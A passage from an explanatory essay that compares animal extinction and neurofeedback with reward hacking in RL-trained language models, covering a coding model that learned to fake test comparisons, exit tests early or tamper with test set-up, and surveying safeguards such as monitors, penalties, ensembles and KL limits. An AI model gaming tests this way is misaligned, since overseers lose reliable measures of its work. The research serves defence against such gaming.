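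A third explanation is that the animal becomes frustrated when an expected reward fails to arrive, and intermittent reward teaches it to continue anyway. *Frustrative nonreward*, a review of this reaction, reports that both the tranquilliser chlordiazepoxide and damage to the hippocampus abolished the effect in rats running down an alley for food. These findings support a role for emotion but do not rule out the memory account, because the hippocampus is also important for memory. A policy's update rule has no counterpart to frustration.

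The explanations are compatible, and different ones may matter in different experiments. People may also keep responding because they follow rules they have worked out for themselves. Mohamed, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effects of Continuous vs. Partial Reinforcement on Extinction Performance*, give this as a possible reason why recent laboratory experiments have found people insensitive to extinction.

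### A coding model that learned to pass faulty tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang stopped rewarding a model's exploits and later rewarded them again. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model, on about 3,200 competition problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. The tests were incomplete and had three known weaknesses, which let a program pass by faking the result of a comparison, stopping the tests early or tampering with their set-up. The model saw only the problem, not the tests or their weaknesses.

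The researchers computed the gold reward from a complete set of tests and did not use it in training. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the faulty tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

The pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 0.86. On the complete tests it peaked at 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12, while the share of hacks approached 0.65. The two pass rates diverged much as proxy and true reward do when a policy over-optimises a reward model.

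The researchers also wanted to know what the model had learned before it began to hack regularly. At each stage of training, they showed it the same problems and programs and asked three questions. Does the program solve the problem? Would a limited set of tests accept it? Is there a way it could pass without solving the problem? Two other AI models graded the answers from 0 to 5, and their averaged labels matched human labels in 92% of the audited examples. The abilities appeared in this order:

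| What happened | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Model begins to judge whether programs are correct | 27 |
| Model begins to predict what the tests will accept | 47 |
| Pass rate on the complete tests peaks | 100 |
| Model begins to explain how a wrong program could pass | 103 |
| Model shows all three abilities on 35% of known hacks | 124 |
| Hacks reach 25% of programs and stay there | 164 |

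The last ability appeared about 60 steps before regular hacking. The combined score, the share of known hacks on which the model showed all three abilities, also helped predict later hacking. When hacks made up less than 5% of programs but the combined score was high, the share of hacks averaged 37% twenty steps later. When hacks already made up 15% to 30% of programs but the score was low, the later share was 25%.

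The model's reasoning about hacks also changed. At step 40, its reasoning presented 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions and described 11% as wrong. By step 200, those figures were 14% and 74%. Similar training produced 8% hacks in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 48% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

The questions probably made the model look more aware of its own situation than it was. They described limited tests and were about how a wrong program might pass them, so a model could do well just by becoming better at reviewing code. The model's answers show that it could recognise a gap in the tests when prompted, but not that it thought about the gap each time it wrote a program.

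Beigi and colleagues also identified patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied the three abilities, and suppressed those patterns. The share of hacks fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy, measured without the faulty tests, barely changed (0.61 to 0.59). But ordinary failures increased, and the model wrote fewer partly correct programs. The patterns evidently help the model pass tests both legitimately and by hacking.

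### Taking the reward away and giving it back

Around step 180, when 40% of programs were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. They did not tell the model about the change.

In three copies, they repaired two of the weaknesses and left one. The model turned to whichever exploit still worked. Sixty steps later, that exploit accounted for 49% to 61% of programs, depending on which one remained, and for 85% to 91% of all hacks. The model became better at explaining the remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began to use it more. The repairs had therefore mostly shifted the hacking to the remaining exploit instead of stopping it. The rats on five levers spread their presses after every lever had stopped producing rewards, whereas the model always had one exploit that still earned reward.

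Another copy received the gold reward. Hacks fell from 40% to 6% of programs within 20 steps and later to 3%, while programs that passed both sets of tests rose towards 49%. The combined recognition score stayed around 0.73. The model could still explain the exploits when asked, although someone looking only at its programs would have concluded that it had unlearned them.

The researchers brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps of gold reward. Hacks returned to 25% of programs in 22 steps, compared with 164 for the original model.

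The most puzzling result came from a copy trained with random rewards. The share of its programs that resembled hacks fell to between 4% and 7%, and its recognition score dropped from 0.74 to about 0.15, whereas the gold reward barely changed the ability to recognize hacks. Random rewards have no average effect on a policy, so something else must have caused both declines, perhaps a penalty for moving away from the original model, clipping or chance.

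### Why the exploits returned so quickly

The nearest counterpart in animals is reacquisition, in which a trainer rewards an extinguished behaviour again. Reynolds (1964), in *Accurate and Rapid Reconditioning of Spaced Responding*, trained animals to wait 20 seconds between responses and then stopped rewarding them. After responding had declined, two well-timed rewards restored the old pattern. The simple value rule cannot explain such a fast return. With constant reward, it takes 22 trials to raise a value from 0 to 0.9 and 21 trials to raise it from 0.1 to 0.9. A learner that stores only this value would have to relearn the behaviour almost from the beginning.

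Training on gold reward differs slightly from extinction. Correct programs continued to earn reward and hacks scored below their group's average, so training pushed against the hacks, somewhat as punishment would. Hacks may still return. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* reports that behaviour can return in its original context after either extinction or punishment suppresses it in another.

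Beigi and colleagues think the rebound fits with the recognition score staying high. On this view, the gold reward taught the model not to use the exploits but didn't erase its knowledge of them, much as extinction teaches a rat not to press in one chamber. Their results are consistent with that view, but two other explanations could account for some or all of the rebound's speed.

The exploits may have returned quickly only because they started from a higher rate, since rare behaviour grows slowly at first. In the two-answer model with a constant reward advantage, an exploit takes about 7.4 times as many updates to grow from 0.4% to 25% as from 3% to 25%. The observed ratio, 164 to 22, is about 7.5. A policy with no hidden memory could therefore have produced the same rebound if the original model had hacked in 0.4% of its programs.

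The same arithmetic shows why some of an exploit remains after training on gold reward. In the two-answer model, reducing an exploit's frequency from 6% to 3% takes almost as many updates as reducing it from 40% to 6%, because training has fewer chances to discourage the exploit as it becomes rare.

The model had also become better at programming in general. Early in training, it was still learning to write programs that passed the tests honestly, and those programs earned most of its reward. By the time the faulty tests came back, it may have had less to gain from improving its honest programs, so the exploits could offer a larger advantage from the start.

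All the copies came from a model that had already learned to hack, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations. Researchers could compare them with a model trained only on gold reward for 260 steps and then given the faulty tests for the first time. If that model also began to hack within about 22 steps, general skill would explain the rebound, but if it took much longer, the earlier experience of hacking must have mattered. The researchers would still have to check that both models began with the same share of hacks, since a higher starting share could explain why one hacked sooner.

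The copy trained on random rewards hacked about as rarely as the copy trained on gold reward, but it had lost most of its ability to recognise exploits. If that ability drives the rebound, hacks should return more slowly in this copy when the faulty tests come back.

### Schedules and persistence in language models

No published experiment seems to vary how often an exploit earns reward and then measure how long a language model keeps using it. Beigi and colleagues changed which programs earned reward but did not compare steady with intermittent reward. To test for a partial reinforcement effect, a researcher could reward an exploit every time in some runs and one time in four in others, then switch each run to gold reward when the exploit reaches a set share of answers. The two-answer model predicts that the exploit would decline equally quickly in both groups. A coding agent that sees its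 failed attempts might give a different result, so both kinds of model would be worth testing.

To test for renewal, a researcher could remove an exploit using gold reward on one kind of prompt, then look for it on other kinds without rewarding it again. The rebound experiment did not test for renewal, because the faulty tests came back and hacks started to earn reward again.

The copies with repaired tests did not show resurgence either, because the exploit that the model turned to was still earning reward. A proper test would begin by rewarding one exploit, then block it while rewarding a second, then block the second as well. Even a simple policy may show a little resurgence in this test. Suppose the first exploit has a probability of 2%, the second 90% and honest work 8%, and only honest work now earns reward. As training lowers the second exploit's probability, some of that probability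 passes to the first, which rises to a little over 3% before it declines. A much larger rise would suggest that the model had retained something about the first exploit beyond its current probability.

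## Safeguards in biofeedback and in reward-model training

Blocking one exploit during training can shift the model to another, as happened when Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three weaknesses in their coding tests. A trainer who adds a safeguard therefore needs to know which exploits it blocks and which remain possible.

### Withholding reward when the route appears

The simplest protection against muscle activity in neurofeedback is a voltage limit. Muscles can produce much larger voltages than the brain, so the software withholds reward and interrupts training when the recording exceeds the limit. According to *Beware*, many researchers have used limits of 100 to 120 microvolts, but the Warsaw recordings show that people can control the display with muscle activity of 70 microvolts or less. The Nencki researchers advise calibrating the limit for each set-up because equipment and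 software affect the recorded values.

Even a well-chosen limit allows some exploitation below it. In the earlier toy model, the signal is brain activity plus five times muscle tension. Suppose the software withholds reward whenever muscle tension is more than one standard deviation (2 units) above its usual level. A trainee can still add up to 10 units to the signal by tensing, while a rise of one standard deviation in brain activity adds only 1 unit.

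A separate sensor is more precise. Some researchers have recorded EMG from the face or neck, or measured chest movements with a belt, and given reward only while these readings stayed low. This takes extra equipment and preparation time, and each sensor covers only one place, so electrodes on the neck could miss a clenched jaw.

AI developers can add a monitor that checks for exploits, and reduce the reward when it finds one. The monitor can be a second model or a probe of the policy's internal activity. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simple penalties mostly failed. Better-designed penalties sharply reduced hacking in some settings, but none fully solved the problem without affecting performance.

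If developers already know the exploit, they can penalise it directly. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with four runs at each penalty weight (λ = 0, 4 and 8). Answers averaged 204 tokens without the penalty and 170 with the strongest one. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left trivia accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence.

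Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty made training favour confident answers instead of long ones. Hedging makes answers longer, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Accuracy clearly fell, but confidence rose only slightly, and the model may also have made more mistakes because it had less space to work out its answers.

Corrections for length can also overshoot. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction on five reward models. When all answers were pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Best-of-n sampling and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure is misleading for these methods.

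### Rewarding a combination of signals

Some neurofeedback protocols reward an increase in one EEG band together with a decrease in others. A trainer might reward more sensorimotor rhythm and less theta and fast beta, because blinking raises theta and tense muscles raise fast beta. Such a protocol can remove the advantage of tensing muscles. In the Warsaw participants who used their muscles, amplitude rose by about one standard deviation in both the rewarded band and the band above it, so they would have received almost no reward for the difference between the two.

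The drawback is that neighbouring bands tend to change together. *Beware* cites correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between their changes during training. Suppose two bands each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the reward is the trained band minus its neighbour. Under the toy model's learning rule, each band changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward. For the trained band this is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, compared with 1 if the trainer had rewarded that band alone, so it rises less than half as fast. Its neighbour falls by the same amount, even if the trainer has no reason to lower it.

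Developers can also score answers on several criteria. Wang and colleagues describe reward models that rate different qualities separately, and rubrics that turn one overall judgement into a checklist. These give developers more to inspect, but if the scores are added up, a strength can still offset a weakness. An answer with 2 points for accuracy and 9 for detail, a total of 11, beats one with 6 for accuracy and 4 for detail, a total of 10. Requiring at least 5 points for accuracy would reverse that result, but the policy could then raise its score by making answers look accurate, for instance by inventing references.

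### Averaging several judges

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that an answer can't win by exploiting a mistake that only one of them makes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, which affected their starting parameters and the text they saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. When they used these reward models to choose among several summaries, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy in:

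- 85.3% of cases with a single reward model;
- 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining;
- 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

Ensembles of reward models did not prevent exploits that every member rewarded. During reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models, even those pretrained separately, had been trained on the same human judgements, so they all overvalued these features.

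Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent information a panel of judges provides. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine language models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best model 71.8%. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

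Disagreement between judges cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. If every judge gives flattery 3 points too many, their scores look the same as they would if flattery deserved those points. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores cannot separate these cases without outside evidence or further assumptions. They also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The averaged scores picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

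Training puts more pressure on an ensemble than a single round of selection does. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models, including the one being trained. Accuracy on maths problems improved at first, then fell while the averaged reward kept rising.

### Sham feedback, reversed training and tests without feedback

Controls can show whether reward caused a change in the signal, but they do not stop people from changing it by an unintended route. In bidirectional training, some people earn reward for raising the signal and others for lowering it. If the signal moves in the same direction in both groups, the cause is probably something other than the reward contingency, such as practice or fatigue.

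However, a difference between the groups does not show how the participants produced it. In the Warsaw experiment, half of the students rewarded for more beta used their muscles, but none of the six rewarded for less beta did, and that alone would have produced a difference between the groups.

Sham feedback separates the effect of making rewards depend on the trainee's own signal from the effects of effort, expectation and time spent in a session. A yoked control is a stricter version, in which each control trainee sees the feedback that another person earned. Both people receive the same rewards at the same moments, whereas a computer-generated sham may give more or fewer rewards than real training. But a yoked trainee who tenses a muscle to test the display may notice that it doesn't respond and stop trying.

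In a test without feedback, the trainer turns off the display and asks the trainee to produce the change again. This shows whether the skill depends on the display, which matters because a child will not have one in the classroom. It does not show whether the change comes from the brain or from muscle, since someone who has learned to tense their forehead can do so without a display.

In AI training, the counterpart of sham feedback is the copy of the model trained on shuffled rewards, described earlier. A language model normally answers users without receiving reward, so a test without reward resembles ordinary use. The developer's main check is a held-out gold evaluation.

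The more independent that evaluation is, the more reward hacking it can reveal. Eisenstein and colleagues judged their trained policies with a larger reward model, fitted to the same human preferences, and with a general language model that had not seen those preferences. The general model revealed more reward hacking. But independent judges may disagree with each other. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that their scores correlated at 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, a developer could reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge they used as the gold measure.

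The evaluation also has to use answers that the trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an evaluator who scores a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even knowing the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can improve one starting policy and harm another, because the two go on to write different answers. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the trained policy's own answers.

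### The KL penalty and early stopping

Developers can also limit how far a policy moves, whatever it is learning. The usual method subtracts a penalty based on the KL divergence, the measure of distance from the original policy introduced earlier. Training then maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is again the original policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that many other such restraints have come and gone, while the KL penalty has remained.

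The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). For the three answers in the earlier example, with scores of 2, 0 and 4, the formula gives:

| Strength of penalty | Careful | Plainly wrong | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| β = 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| β = 1 | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| β = 0.5 | 47% | 1% | 52% |
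| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A strong penalty limits the exploit but also preserves many of the plainly wrong answers. The penalty is less effective against exploits that the original policy already uses. If that policy had invented references in 10% of its answers, with correspondingly fewer plainly wrong answers, training with a penalty of β = 1 would raise that share to 57%.

Experiments show the same trade-off. In *ODIN* (2024), a larger penalty kept answers from becoming too long but lowered their win score against other answers. Gao and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping in their experiments.

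The KL penalty can still be very useful when nobody knows where to stop training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. When the reward model was trained to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers, policies did better without the penalty. The penalty evidently compensates for inflated scores, and without them it mainly restricts learning.

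Some developers move the reference point during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing π₀ with the current policy worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. This lets the policy keep improving in small stages. But if an exploit is already common when the reference is replaced, it becomes part of the new reference, and the penalty then discourages the policy from dropping it.

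Early stopping needs no penalty, but the developer has to notice when quality starts to fall, which a gold evaluation during training can show. Wang and colleagues also describe warning signs that don't require a gold evaluation, such as rising uncertainty in the reward model or answers that look unusual in its internal representation.

### Confining updates to a trusted direction

The KL penalty limits the distance a policy moves but not the direction. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restrict the direction. They first train the model briefly on clean worked examples and record how each table of parameters changes. A standard decomposition then finds the K directions that account for most of this change. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each update G with

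G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the K trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to those that mattered more in the clean training. Multiplying by Uᵀ measures how much of the update lies along each direction, and multiplying by U turns the weighted amounts back into an update with no component outside those directions.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, using about 24,000 maths problems and a loophole in the prompts. They measured true reward with the loophole removed:

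| Training method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

True reward also fell to zero by the second pass with two other methods, which smooth training without choosing a direction. But a developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have kept a true reward of 0.505, so most of the new method's advantage comes from avoiding the collapse.

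The protection may also be temporary. With one trusted direction, the model had not reached the hacking stage after 400 steps, but with five or ten it reached that stage after only about 200. The reported batch settings suggest that two passes take about 190 steps, so the results in the last column may stop just before the exploit begins to spread. The study was preliminary and covered only one model and one loophole. An exploit that improves as the model gets better at the real task, such as writing more persuasive working, might lie largely within the trusted directions.

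Biofeedback has only rough counterparts to these limits. A clinician can end the training after a few sessions, or stop rewarding increases once a rhythm reaches a chosen range. But a cap on the signal is narrower than a KL penalty, which covers every change in the policy's answers, including changes that don't affect the score. Nobody can measure all the changes in a trainee's behaviour that way, or confine learning to selected connections in the brain. Neal Miller's use of curare came closest to blocking a direction of change, but it only paralysed the muscles, and the brain could still send commands to them.

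### Replacing the signal

A trainer can look for a better signal instead of guarding a poor one. *Beware* mentions programs that remove muscle activity from an EEG, but most need many electrodes, and a typical neurofeedback set-up has only a few. Even a perfectly clean signal would be only an indirect measure of attention or health. He and colleagues improved the signal in a different way by using beta bursts instead of average beta power, because bursts predicted reaction time when average power did not.

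AI developers have more freedom to change the reward model. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared creative-writing models trained with two kinds of reward model. One kind gave a single score, and the other wrote out an assessment before judging. The model trained with written assessments added 86% less unnecessary explanation to its stories and poems, and its responses were 31% shorter overall. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the change in reward model may not explain the whole difference.

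Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers, so that raters can correct scores the policy has learned to exploit. If raters now prefer a careful answer to one with invented references in 60% of pairs, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the careful answer ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, where it used to trail by 2. At 40%, it still trails by 0.4 points, and training continues to favour the invented references. Retraining therefore corrects the ranking only if raters notice the invented references often enough to prefer the careful answer in more than half of the pairs.

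Replacing the raters with the policy's own judgements removes the outside check they provide. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a reward model that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. They cite work in which self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data. Some developers instead train the reward model against the policy's latest exploits, but they also need an independent way to recognise an exploit.

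### Which safeguards require knowing the route

The safeguards differ in what the trainer has to know before training starts:

| Safeguard | Must the trainer already know the route? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage limit, extra sensor or length penalty | Yes | A way to measure the route |
| One band up and its neighbour down | Yes | A band that the route moves more than the target does |
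| Several scoring criteria | Partly | At least one criterion that the exploit fails |
| Ensemble of reward models | No | Judges that make different mistakes |
| Sham feedback or random rewards | No | Enough trainees or training runs |
| Held-out gold evaluation | No | A measure without the same weakness |
| KL penalty or early stopping | No | A good choice of strength or stopping point |
| Trusted direction | No | Clean examples of the task |
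| Retrained reward model | No | Raters who recognise the exploit when they see it |

Trainers can combine the two kinds by using a general check to discover a route and then a specific safeguard to block it. In the Warsaw experiment, for example, raw recordings revealed the muscle activity, which software could detect in later sessions by monitoring amplitude between 22 and 45 Hz.
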